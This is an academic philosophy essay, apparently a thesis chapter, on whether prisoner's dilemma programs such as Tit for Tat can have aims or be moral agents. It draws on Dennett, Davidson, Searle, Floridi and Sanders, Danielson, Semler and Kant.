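The best case for treating aims as a matter of interpretation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, because he explains how an interpretation can be right or wrong. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature to work out the computer's future physical states. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as designed and work through the instructions in its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win, and ask what its best move would be. Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like another person.

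At that point Dennett claimed only that we can predict such a machine by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. Ten years later, he argued in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) that anything the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is a version of interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to behave in a way best explained by ascribing them.

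An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts a thing's behaviour is an objective fact, so the thing's aims are not whatever the observer likes. Robert Nozick tested this with imaginary Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles alone. They don't need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what was going on unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

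In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern of this kind is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data. For example, we can always describe a grid of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, we can describe the grid more briefly by giving the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. If listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves, that bar pattern is no longer there.

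The test is easy to apply to a tournament. Listing Tit for Tat's moves in a match of 200 rounds takes 200 bits. If we already have its partner's moves, "cooperate first, then copy" replaces the whole list without exceptions. The hypothesis that Tit for Tat maximises its points works well if the partner is Always Defect, when the opening move is the only possible exception. If the partner moves at random, about 100 of the 200 moves are exceptions, and the hypothesis saves no bits. So Tit for Tat's play has a real pattern, but it is less clear that the pattern has anything to do with aims, because the short description that fits it doesn't include any.

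Dennett also allows that two different interpretations of the same person can both be good. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well in the long run, and each is occasionally wrong where the other is right. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

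Aaronson might likewise say that utility and morality are two equally good interpretations of the same moves. But Brown and Jones both have to predict Ella well to stay in business, and Dennett thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong and can be recognised by the absurd stories needed to defend them. His example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Crediting Tit for Tat with an unshakeable belief that a random player will retaliate is almost as absurd.

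### Lecterns and thermostats

If a thing has aims whenever we can predict its behaviour well by attributing aims to it, then everything may have aims. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. The same reasoning works for a stone. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power.

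Dennett accepts that the thermostat has beliefs, but only very limited ones. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. At most, we can say that it believes something is too F and does K to change it. Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest dealer. Each improvement makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and so harder to deny that its states are about heat. He sees no point on the way from thermostat to person at which real representation suddenly begins.

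Tit for Tat seems to be at the thermostat's level or slightly below it, because it has no equivalent of a set temperature. If someone connected its code to a switch and a lamp, the lamp would show the switch's position a moment earlier. The program's one internal state is about a partner only because someone has entered it in a tournament. Even on Dennett's view, then, it would be a stretch to read its defection in round two as an intention to punish.

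Tit for Tat also has some of the lectern's problem, because anyone who knows the rule can predict every move from it and gains nothing by adding gratitude and resentment. A defender of the intentional stance could reply that this depends on who is predicting, since a spectator who has never seen the code might find talk of gratitude useful. But Dennett himself does not want a thing to have beliefs for one observer and none for a cleverer one.

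In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett avoids this difficulty by ascribing aims only where they unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by different things that it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. In each of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat fails Bennett's condition because one mechanism closes the switch every time, and Tit for Tat fails it for the same reason. A program that won its partners' cooperation by several unrelated methods, depending on the partner, would have a better claim to having aims. Formal tests of intention are meant to make such claims precise, and researchers have also applied them to language models.

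### Davidson's stricter demands

Donald Davidson also held that we find out what others believe and want by interpreting them, but he asked much more of anything that we can interpret. If we don't know a speaker's language, we can't tell what she believes until we know what her words mean, or what her words mean until we know what she believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that his principle of charity breaks this circle by having the interpreter assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true from the interpreter's own standpoint. Davidson later split the principle into correspondence, the assumption that her beliefs are largely true, and coherence, the assumption that she is largely rational.

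Charity by itself would not exclude programs, since we could always try to find a reading on which a program's moves make sense. Davidson's other condition excludes most of them. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that to think at all, a creature must have the concept of error, of being mistaken by its own standards. This requires a concept of objective truth, which he believes only creatures that communicate with others can have. Tit for Tat doesn't communicate with anyone in the relevant sense, and it has no standards of its own by which it could be mistaken.

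Davidson also applied his view to computers. He argues that a system may contain representations of ends and strategies without our being able to interpret it as having those ends or strategies. On this view, a mentalist who finds a preference in the code of the program that calculates expected points has not shown that the program has that preference. For Davidson, knowing the code is like knowing an organism's neurophysiology. Neither is enough unless we can also ascribe to the program or organism a whole network of concepts that it acquired through dealing with the world around it.

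He makes a related objection to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers to questions. Good answers are evidence that the computer has mastered the syntax of the language. To find out whether it means anything by them, the judge would have to see which things in the world it is responding to, and the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". A list of Cs and Ds would show the judge even less of what is outside.

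Davidson's demand for language is hard to accept in full. It would deny beliefs and intentions to babies and to animals that are ingenious at getting food. Some readers take him to mean only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks, which is easier to believe. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that he assumes his view of the mind, and that his account of interpretation doesn't support it. Even so, Davidson was an interpretivist of a kind and would not have ascribed aims to any program in the tournament, and anyone who uses interpretivism to defend Aaronson has to address that.

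### Borrowed meaning

John Searle thought that interpreting a program as having aims could not give it aims of its own. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) opens with a passage from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which argues that a program only manipulates formal symbols that mean nothing in themselves. Searle says the meaning that computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...". Philosophers call this derived or borrowed meaning, as opposed to the original meaning that thoughts are supposed to have. The ink in a shopping list, for example, means "eggs" only because people read it that way.

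In the tournament, Tit for Tat opens by producing the symbol C, which counts as cooperation because the tournament's software treats it that way. If someone rewrote that software so that C counted as defection and D as cooperation, Tit for Tat would open by defecting, even though its own code had not changed.

On Dennett's account, a thermostat's state is about one particular boiler because the device is fastened to that boiler. He thinks human beliefs get their objects in the same way, through people's connections with the world. He borrows Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except for some difference that people can't detect. If you changed places with your replica there, you would never notice, just as a thermostat can't detect whether it is regulating a room or a water tank. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar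 because that is the one you have been dealing with.

People have so many connections with their surroundings that they would notice almost any other substitution, but Dennett regards this difference, though very great, as one of degree. He argues that only its role in regulating behaviour could make an internal state a representation. On this view, people have no extra ingredient called original meaning that machines lack. Anyone who shares Searle's starting point will feel that this leaves out what needs explaining, which is that people understand what their own thoughts are about.

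The disagreement makes little practical difference for the short programs in these tournaments. Searle's argument implies that Tit for Tat means nothing by its moves, and Dennett's implies that it means about as much by them as a thermostat does. The disagreement matters much more for programs that can sense the world and act on it in many ways.

### Interpreting and evaluating

In his fourth step, Aaronson talks of imposing "some other interpretation" on the moves, such as one that tries to measure morality. This conflates two claims. One, made by interpretivists, is that whether a thing has an intention depends on what best explains its behaviour. The other is that an evaluator may apply any standard to any behaviour.

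An interpretation of a program's aims has to fit the program's moves, and the next move may show that the interpretation was wrong. Eigenmoses takes the moves as given and returns a number. Since it doesn't predict any moves, no move could refute it. It can score a program without supposing that the program has aims, just as judges at a dog show measure a spaniel against the breed standard without supposing that the spaniel is trying to meet it.

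Singer-Clark's scores depend only on the claim about evaluators. Searle could have computed them without giving up anything he believed about machines. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who hold that moral agency doesn't require a mind, also don't need to ascribe aims first. But the claim about evaluators is very weak. We could also grade rivers for generosity by whether they water the fields in a dry year, but that wouldn't show that the grades are moral judgements of the rivers. If a moral score for Tit for Tat is any better, the reason must lie in what moral standards apply to, which Aaronson's argument doesn't address.

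Interpretivism could also be true without supporting the scores. Dennett noted in 1971 that we successfully treat chess computers as having beliefs and desires, whether or not they have any place in "the community of moral agents". Gudmunsen similarly argues that many artificial agents already have intentional states, because their internal states work in a way that others can suitably interpret as intentional, but that none of these agents is yet a moral agent.

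Sharing enough values with someone to understand them is different from evaluating them. Davidson argues that we can't work out what others want without relying on our own values, since we have to find them largely intelligible by our own standards. But an interpreter who relies on her values to discover that a burglar wants the silver can still disapprove of him for wanting it.

Dennett's comparison in *True Believers* goes in the opposite direction from Aaronson's. To illustrate the idea that belief is a matter of interpretation, he likens asking whether a person has a particular belief to asking whether the person is immoral, or has style or talent. People tend to start answering such questions by saying that it depends what you're interested in. He thinks this is too simple an account of belief, because predictions based on beliefs succeed or fail whatever anybody's interests are. Moral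 scores face no comparable test. The hypothesis that Tit for Tat is after points failed against a random partner, and people with very different moral views can all see that it failed. When eigenmoses scores the persecuted 2% as evil, we have to rely on a moral view of our own to say that the score is wrong.

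## The view that moral agency does not require a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that moral standards can apply to a program that has no mind. On their view, which they call "mind-less morality", something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They admit that having to count some software as moral agents is a drawback of this view.

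### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start their argument from the way people describe things. Suppose we overhear three people discussing an object. Anne says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben says the engine isn't the original one, and Carole says its market value is stable. They are probably talking about a car, and each has picked out the features that matter to them. Floridi and Sanders call such a selection a level of abstraction, which they define more exactly as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a definite set of possible values and a statement of which feature it represents.

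The cooperation matrix in Singer-Clark's tournament is a level of abstraction in this sense, and the order of moves isn't among its observables.

Floridi and Sanders think we should choose a level before asking whether something is an agent. At a level that records only whether a thing affects its surroundings, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person is. They exclude the earthquake by adding three criteria:

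- *Interactivity*: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the thing can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

In Floridi and Sanders's view, an agent is a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. In their example, a hospital's security camera shows two carers, H and W, who respond to patients, make changes without prompting and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H then kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a human being and the other is a machine, but a viewer can't tell which. They argue that if we would call both carers moral agents before finding out, we have accepted that a machine can be a moral agent.

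Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, start from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, which people bring about, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. They argue that autonomous programs have produced a new, hybrid kind. Ordinary tournament play doesn't obviously produce evil of any kind, because when one program defects, its partner loses only points. Whether a defection is evil becomes a serious question if the points stand for something that matters, such as money or doses of medicine.

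### Tit for Tat and a learning program

Even then, Tit for Tat doesn't qualify. It is interactive, since each player's moves affect the other. But it isn't autonomous, because the only thing it stores is its partner's last move, which changes only when the partner moves. It isn't adaptable either, because its rule never changes. Hiding the code makes no difference, since anyone who watches a few rounds can see that it copies its partner. Always Cooperate and Always Defect fail too, so these criteria do little to help defend Singer-Clark's scores.

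Grudger is harder to classify. After a partner's first defection, it stops cooperating, even if the partner cooperates again, so to someone who sees only the moves, the defection seems to have changed its rule. The code contains one fixed rule and a stored record that the partner has defected. Grudger therefore looks adaptable from outside, although it still isn't autonomous. If we added an occasional random move, it would seem to meet all three criteria.

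Floridi and Sanders find the same dependence on the observer in a machine that does learn. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built MENACE, which plays noughts and crosses, out of matchboxes and beads. Each of the roughly 300 boxes represents a position in which MENACE may have to move, and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. A bead picked at random from the box for the current position determines the move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves MENACE made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads of the same colours, and eventually MENACE stops losing.

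Someone who watches a single game can't see MENACE learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable. Over a long series of games its play improves, and it meets all three criteria. If we open the boxes, though, we find that only the number of beads has changed, not the rule for drawing and replacing them. Floridi and Sanders say that MENACE isn't an agent at that level.

We could build a similar machine for the prisoner's dilemma using five boxes, one for the opening move and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* favours learning over fixed constraints because defining a machine's ethics from the top down, according to any one type of morality, is difficult and can be risky. By these criteria, however, a learning program has no advantage once we can read its code, because it is then no more adaptable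 than Tit for Tat.

### What the designer can see

Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on the level at which a program is described, which is hard to accept. The code of the Axelrod library is public, so a learning program in it would be an agent to a spectator who hadn't read the code and stop being one once the spectator read it. Floridi and Sanders reply that most users can't see the code of the software they use, so the appropriate level leaves it out. They also argue that some levels are better than others, because we can compare how informative they are and how well they fit the data. But a level that includes the code is usually more informative, and the program is not an agent at that level.

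Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, base their criticism on this difference between observers. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and ask whether anything can modify the table that controls the program. Tit for Tat's table has three entries, and nothing that happens in a match can alter them. They argue that a program with an unmodifiable table may look like a person to its users, but that its designer can see the difference. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

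One possible defence is that the designer's view would count against people's agency too. If scientists could describe a person completely as a set of states and fixed rules, that person wouldn't be adaptable at that level of description either. I think this is a good reply to anyone who says that following rules is incompatible with agency, but it works less well against Grodzinsky and colleagues, who ask whether experience can rewrite the table. On a natural reading, the beads in MENACE are a table that experience rewrites, and the designer can see this too. Their question therefore separates MENACE from Tit for Tat even when the code is open, which Floridi and Sanders can't do.

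The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because we can describe Grudger either as having one fixed table that includes an entry for whether the partner has ever defected, or as having two tables and replacing one with the other after the partner's first defection. Both descriptions predict the same moves.

Another criticism is that the criteria are too broad. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus also meet all three. If so, one octopus would contain eight further agents, and each could be a moral agent if it could do harm.

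### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether a moral agent is good. A function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and human beings use ethical judgement to agree on a limit for that number. The agent is good if the number never goes above the limit, and evil if any of its actions pushes the number over. In their examples, a hospital heating system is good as long as it keeps patients' actual well-being close enough to the desired level, and an email filter is good if it misfiles no more than a fixed percentage of messages.

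For a tournament, we could count the times a program defects against a partner that has never defected, and set the limit at zero. Tit for Tat would then behave well and Always Defect would fail in the first round. If we instead limited defections to 10% of rounds, Tit for Tat would pass against Always Cooperate and fail against Always Defect. As with Singer-Clark's scores, the formula gives no basis for choosing between these limits. The threshold is also very strict, because a program that once defected by mistake would be evil however well it played afterwards, which is roughly how Grudger treats its partners.

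It is also unclear whether a threshold measures morality. Floridi imagines a company selling a game in which MENACE is the opponent. If MENACE still loses after a reasonable learning period, customers will find the game too easy and the product may fail. On his account, MENACE's behaviour is then unethical. Most of us would call the game bad without thinking that the matchboxes had done anything morally wrong.

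### Purpose, intention, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders expect four objections to their view that moral agency does not require a mind. The easiest to answer is that programs have no purposes. They reply that many programs behave in goal-directed ways, and that we could make goal-directedness a further criterion without excluding those programs. This is reasonable, but it defends only the programs that meet the added criterion, and Tit for Tat probably would not.

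Another objection is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does. Floridi and Sanders call intentional states a "nice but unnecessary condition" for moral agency. They argue that we should judge agents by what we can observe, because we have no direct access to anyone's mental states. Whether someone meant to take part in the "moral game" matters later, when we ask if they are responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still regard people as moral agents if they were zombies without thoughts or feelings.

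The difficulty of observing intentions doesn't make them irrelevant. Juries can't observe a defendant's intentions either, but they infer them from what he did, and the verdict may depend on them. The appeal to consequentialism is weak too. A consequentialist can say that a zombie made the world worse, but this doesn't make the zombie a moral agent, since she can also say it of a flood. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) make a related criticism in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*. A hiring program can affect people's lives without understanding justice or harm, and they argue that its output is behaviour but not action. This assumes that action requires mental states. Floridi and Sanders deny that assumption, but they give little reason to abandon the ordinary distinction between behaviour and action.

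Their answer about freedom is the least convincing. They say that artificial agents are free because they aren't deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But Tit for Tat is deterministic, and although a program that moves at random isn't, a random number generator doesn't seem to make it any freer. Saying that a program could have *chosen* differently also assumes that it makes choices, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

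They take the objection about responsibility most seriously, and concede that it would be ridiculous to scold software. They answer it by separating responsibility from accountability. They call an agent accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, the agent must also have had the right intentional states. Parents tell small children that they have behaved badly before the children are old enough to be responsible. A rescue dog that finds a buried skier has done something good, even though the dog was only playing a game. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, was still the source of those acts, although he had tried to avoid them.

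These examples show that we can evaluate conduct without blaming anybody. They are weaker support for the claim that moral agency doesn't require a mind, because the child, the dog and Oedipus all have one. Oedipus meant to kill the man he met on the road, but didn't know that the man was his father.

If we take the mind away, it becomes difficult to distinguish being accountable from being a cause. Floridi and Sanders say that we can re-engineer a harmful program without punishing it, just as we don't punish a river when we build up its banks. They would modify, isolate or delete the program. But these measures work equally well on programs that don't meet their criteria for agency, such as Tit for Tat, which a programmer can correct by changing one line. If adaptability makes a moral difference between a program and a river, Floridi and Sanders need to explain why.

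### Danielson's programs

The philosopher David Gauthier gives a different reason for thinking that a program could be moral. He treats morality as a constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest, and argues that it is rational to accept this constraint if others do. His constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by defecting, while a straightforward maximiser would defect. If players can recognise each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers get the benefits of cooperation that straightforward maximisers miss.

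In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) used a tournament of programs. His moral robots are programs that can read one another's code, so they can test what a partner would do before making a move. This lets them cooperate even if they play only once, when Tit for Tat would have no previous move to copy.

A conditional cooperator, which is Gauthier's constrained maximiser in program form, cooperates if its test shows that its partner will cooperate with it. When two conditional cooperators meet, the test may never finish, because each one's choice depends on the other's. One simple solution is for each to compare the two programs first and cooperate if they are identical, but conditional cooperators that are written differently would need another way to recognise each other.

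Danielson goes further with the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with a partner that would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection. It defects against Always Cooperate, since it loses nothing by doing so.

With the usual payoffs, and assuming that the tests work, one game against each type (including a copy of itself) gives these points:

| Points earned against: | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
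|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Always Defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both of the programs that constrain themselves beat Always Defect. When two conditional cooperators meet, either could score 5 points and leave the other with 0 by defecting while the other cooperates, but both cooperate and score 3 each. Danielson, like Gauthier, counts this as moral constraint. This judgement is about how the program is disposed to behave, and it doesn't require the program to have feelings or good intentions. Critics may reply that constraint that benefits the agent is only prudence, which raises the question of whether moral credit requires the right reasons.

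The reciprocal cooperator's extra 2 points come entirely from exploiting Always Cooperate. Danielson evidently saw the difficulty, since he titled the chapter after the one on reciprocal cooperation "A Moral Monster?"

This behaviour has a fairly good defence. In a population of conditional cooperators, Always Cooperate also earns 3 points a game, so it can become more common by chance. If it makes up a share *x* of the population, a newly arrived Always Defect earns an average of 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*, points, which is more than 3 once *x* is above one half. A large share of unconditional cooperators therefore lets exploiters spread. Reciprocal cooperators protect cooperation among the rest by keeping that share small.

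I don't think this is enough to clear the reciprocal cooperator. It would exploit Always Cooperate even if there were no exploiters and none could ever arrive. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, suggests that the prisoner's dilemma can represent contracts. The reciprocal cooperator would then be a trader who cheats only the customers who would never retaliate.

Singer-Clark's scores are consistent with this. Of the four programs in the table, the conditional cooperator scores highest under eigenmoses, at 0.71. The reciprocal cooperator and Always Cooperate both score 0.41, and Always Defect scores −0.41. Under eigenjesus, the reciprocal cooperator scores 0.40, well below Always Cooperate and the conditional cooperator, which both score 0.65.

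The exploitation is less of a problem for Danielson's main claim, that moral robots can do better than amoral ones, because the conditional cooperator also beats Always Defect, by 10 points to 8, and exploits nobody. The reciprocal cooperator constrains itself only where it has to, which shows that constraint alone isn't enough for morality and that it also matters who benefits from the constraint.

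### Moral agency without consciousness

Other philosophers require more of a moral agent than these programs have, but less than people have. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes a scale proposed by the philosopher James Moor. Ethical impact agents, such as a watch that helps its owner keep appointments, are at the bottom. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money, have values built into their design. Explicit ethical agents can recognise morally relevant information and base decisions on it, while full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. A program that calculated each partner's eigenmoses score and cooperated only with those above zero would look a little like an explicit ethical agent. Tit for Tat is lower on the scale, where Misselhorn doubts that we should speak of agents.

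Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, removes only one requirement from the top of this scale. She argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious, in the sense of having experiences that feel like something. She describes the criteria of Floridi and Sanders as highly revisionary, and keeps a more usual idea of a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This requires four capacities:

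- acting intentionally, which involves states such as beliefs, desires and intentions
- having moral concepts, such as wrongness or equality
- responding to moral reasons
- understanding morality

Semler argues that each of these is possible without consciousness. For action, she points out that many ordinary mental states don't feel like anything. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and bring her passport when she travels there, without the belief feeling like anything. She can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. The leading theories explain belief by what it represents, how it affects behaviour or how well it accounts for behaviour, and none of these requires feelings.

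These examples are persuasive about particular beliefs and desires, but they all involve conscious people. Someone could accept that a conscious person has many unfelt beliefs and still doubt that a being who had never felt anything could have any. Semler's appeal to theories of belief answers that doubt better than her examples do. Moral concepts are a harder case, because some of them, such as pain, are closely connected with experience. Some critics argue that nothing can understand what it means to hurt someone unless it has felt pain itself.

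Even if Semler is right that none of the four capacities requires consciousness, her argument doesn't show that simple game programs are moral agents. She says that toddlers can act but aren't yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She also suggests that having concepts may require being able to recombine them, so that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. Tit for Tat can't recombine anything. It has an entry for what to do after D, but no concept of D as a wrong, a betrayal or even a move in a game. The reciprocal cooperator runs a more complicated test of whether defection would go unpunished, but it can't represent the result as a reason against defecting.

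In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler applies the same standards to the language models and reinforcement learning systems of the time. She argues that they lacked mental states, whether we go by interpretivism or look for internal representations, and so couldn't act intentionally.

Semler's thesis also distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, whom we can also hold responsible for what they do. This distinction is close to the one between accountability and responsibility, but Semler sets a stricter standard for programs and argues that existing systems were far from being either kind of agent. She begins with the example of Tommy, who destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy has done something wrong depends partly on whether Tommy is a human being, a giraffe or a strong gust of wind. By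 her standards, Tit for Tat, like the wind, is not a moral agent.

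## The view that conduct without intention is not moral conduct

If Tit for Tat is no more a moral agent than the wind, scoring its moves for morality may make no sense. Several separate arguments lead to this conclusion, and rejecting one does not answer the others. A program might not act at all, or it might act without the right reasons, without making any moral judgement, or without feeling anything. It might also do only what its author decided it would do.

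### Acts and events

According to Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, agents are intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are agents in this sense, although only people can deliberate about reasons. Trees are not agents, because they grow leaves without performing any act.

The standard account of action explains this difference by what caused the behaviour. As Semler sets it out, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions caused it in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why the last condition matters. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally.

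The account allows for accidental actions. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to light a room and so warns a burglar he didn't know was there. Warning the burglar is still his act, because it is the same act as flipping the switch, which he meant to do. Similarly, a human player who presses the key for D when she wanted C defects by mistake, but the defection is still her act because she meant to press a key.

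Tit for Tat has no equivalent of a human player's intention to press a key. It outputs D in round two because it has stored D, and it has no beliefs or desires that could have caused the output. On the standard account, the output isn't an act under any description, and "defect" is only its name in the game. If moral standards apply only to acts, they don't apply to this output.

One reply is that some behaviour falls between an intended act and the growth of a leaf. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking across a table with one whose legs somebody is moving with strings. Only the first spider is moving its legs, and we can see this without assuming it has a plan. Semler mentions minimal accounts of agency that require only behaviour directed at a goal or norm, so bacteria and simple programs that learn from rewards count as agents. Tollon (2019) also argues, in *Moral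 Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, that the standard account makes unwarranted metaphysical assumptions even about people. Like Floridi and Sanders, he adds that we can't observe anyone else's inner states.

This last point is a poor defence of Tit for Tat, because anyone can read its code and see that it stores only one move. The spider example is more helpful, since it shows that a thing can do something without intending to. But hardly anybody thinks a spider does something wrong when it eats its mate. Himma could allow that spiders act and still exclude them from moral evaluation, because he thinks moral standards apply only to behaviour they should guide. Moral standards can't guide a spider, or a program that has no way to represent them.

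Requiring an intentional act each time also raises a problem. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school has done wrong, but he didn't forget intentionally under any description. A defender of the requirement will say that the father could have remembered, and that he is the kind of being that forms intentions and keeps to them. This answer is sensible and still excludes Tit for Tat, but it moves the requirement from the conduct to the agent. Conduct without intention can then be moral conduct, as long as whoever is responsible for it can have intentions.

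### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper's conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth, because he doesn't act from duty.

Danielson's conditional cooperator closely resembles this shopkeeper. It never exploits anybody, and Gauthier argues for being that sort of player because it benefits the player. If Kant is right, a tournament in which constrained programs outscore unconstrained ones doesn't show that the constrained programs deserve any moral credit.

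More recent accounts of moral worth require less of the agent than Kant did. On Nomy Arpaly's account, an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she acted for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) uses Arpaly's account against algorithms. The shopkeeper still fails, because he charges a fair price for the sake of his profits, and what makes it right is what he owes the child. But an agent need not be thinking about duty. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being.

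Someone could use this account to defend Tit for Tat. Suppose it is right to cooperate in round ten because the partner cooperated in round nine. The partner's cooperation also causes Tit for Tat to cooperate, so the program seems to respond to the fact that makes its move right.

A cause of behaviour isn't necessarily a reason for which anyone acts. Smoke is a good reason to leave a building, but a smoke alarm that responds to smoke does not act for that reason. Semler follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in taking a reason to be a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and an agent who acts for a reason has to treat it that way. Véliz makes the same point with the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. Tit for Tat's stored C is likewise an instruction.

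Even if we grant all this, we can still ask whether Tit for Tat did the right thing. Kant thought the shopkeeper did. The child paid an honest price, and would have paid the same if the shopkeeper had loved honesty for its own sake. We can likewise judge that a program made the right move without giving it credit. A strict Kantian might object that even the shopkeeper acts on a maxim, the principle behind his decision, and that a program has no maxims to test. But this repeats the argument that programs don't act, and the right-reasons argument doesn't strengthen it.

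Some wrongs do require an intention. A lie, as most people use the word, is meant to deceive, so an agent without intentions can produce a false statement but cannot lie. Nor can it take revenge. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is different because the payoffs define it, and the partner loses the same number of points whether or not the move was intended.

### Weapons without reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use the right-reasons argument against autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that opposes their view, they hold that deploying such weapons in war would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions just as well as people do, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They intend this as a strong objection, but one that a large enough benefit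 could outweigh.

Purves and his colleagues compare the weapon with a soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a race he hates, but who kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would object to sending him to fight, even if he obeyed every rule of war. They take this to support the view that acting rightly requires the right intention. This view goes further than Kant's remark about the shopkeeper.

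The racist isn't a close match for the weapon, since he has terrible reasons and it has none. They therefore add a soldier who is a sociopath and isn't moved by moral considerations. We would be uneasy about him too, but it is hard to tell how much of the unease comes from doubting that he would behave well in an unforeseen situation. If we were certain that he would, much of the unease might disappear.

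The argument also implies that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. An ordinary mine makes no choice, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Purves and his colleagues accept this result, but reply that the benefit of sparing civilians also has to be weighed. It still seems strange to object to a mine because it can recognise a child.

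These examples are all about whether people should send a certain soldier or lay a certain mine. Someone could agree with every verdict and still judge that the racist soldier did what he ought to have done when he held his fire and let a prisoner live.

### Helping without moral judgement

A bee that stings to defend its hive dies as a result, and we don't usually call the bee brave. The philosopher Richard Joyce separates helpful behaviour from morality in general. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Evolution of Morality*, a review of his book of that name, explains that he begins with the ways in which natural selection can favour organisms that help others of their kind. He then argues that having a morality takes something more, and describes what it consists of:

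- a distinctive subject matter, which is how people treat one another
- emotions such as guilt
- judgements that express attitudes but are also assertions, and so can be true or false
- "practical clout", which combines authority with inescapability, so that nobody can opt out of a moral demand or shrug it off

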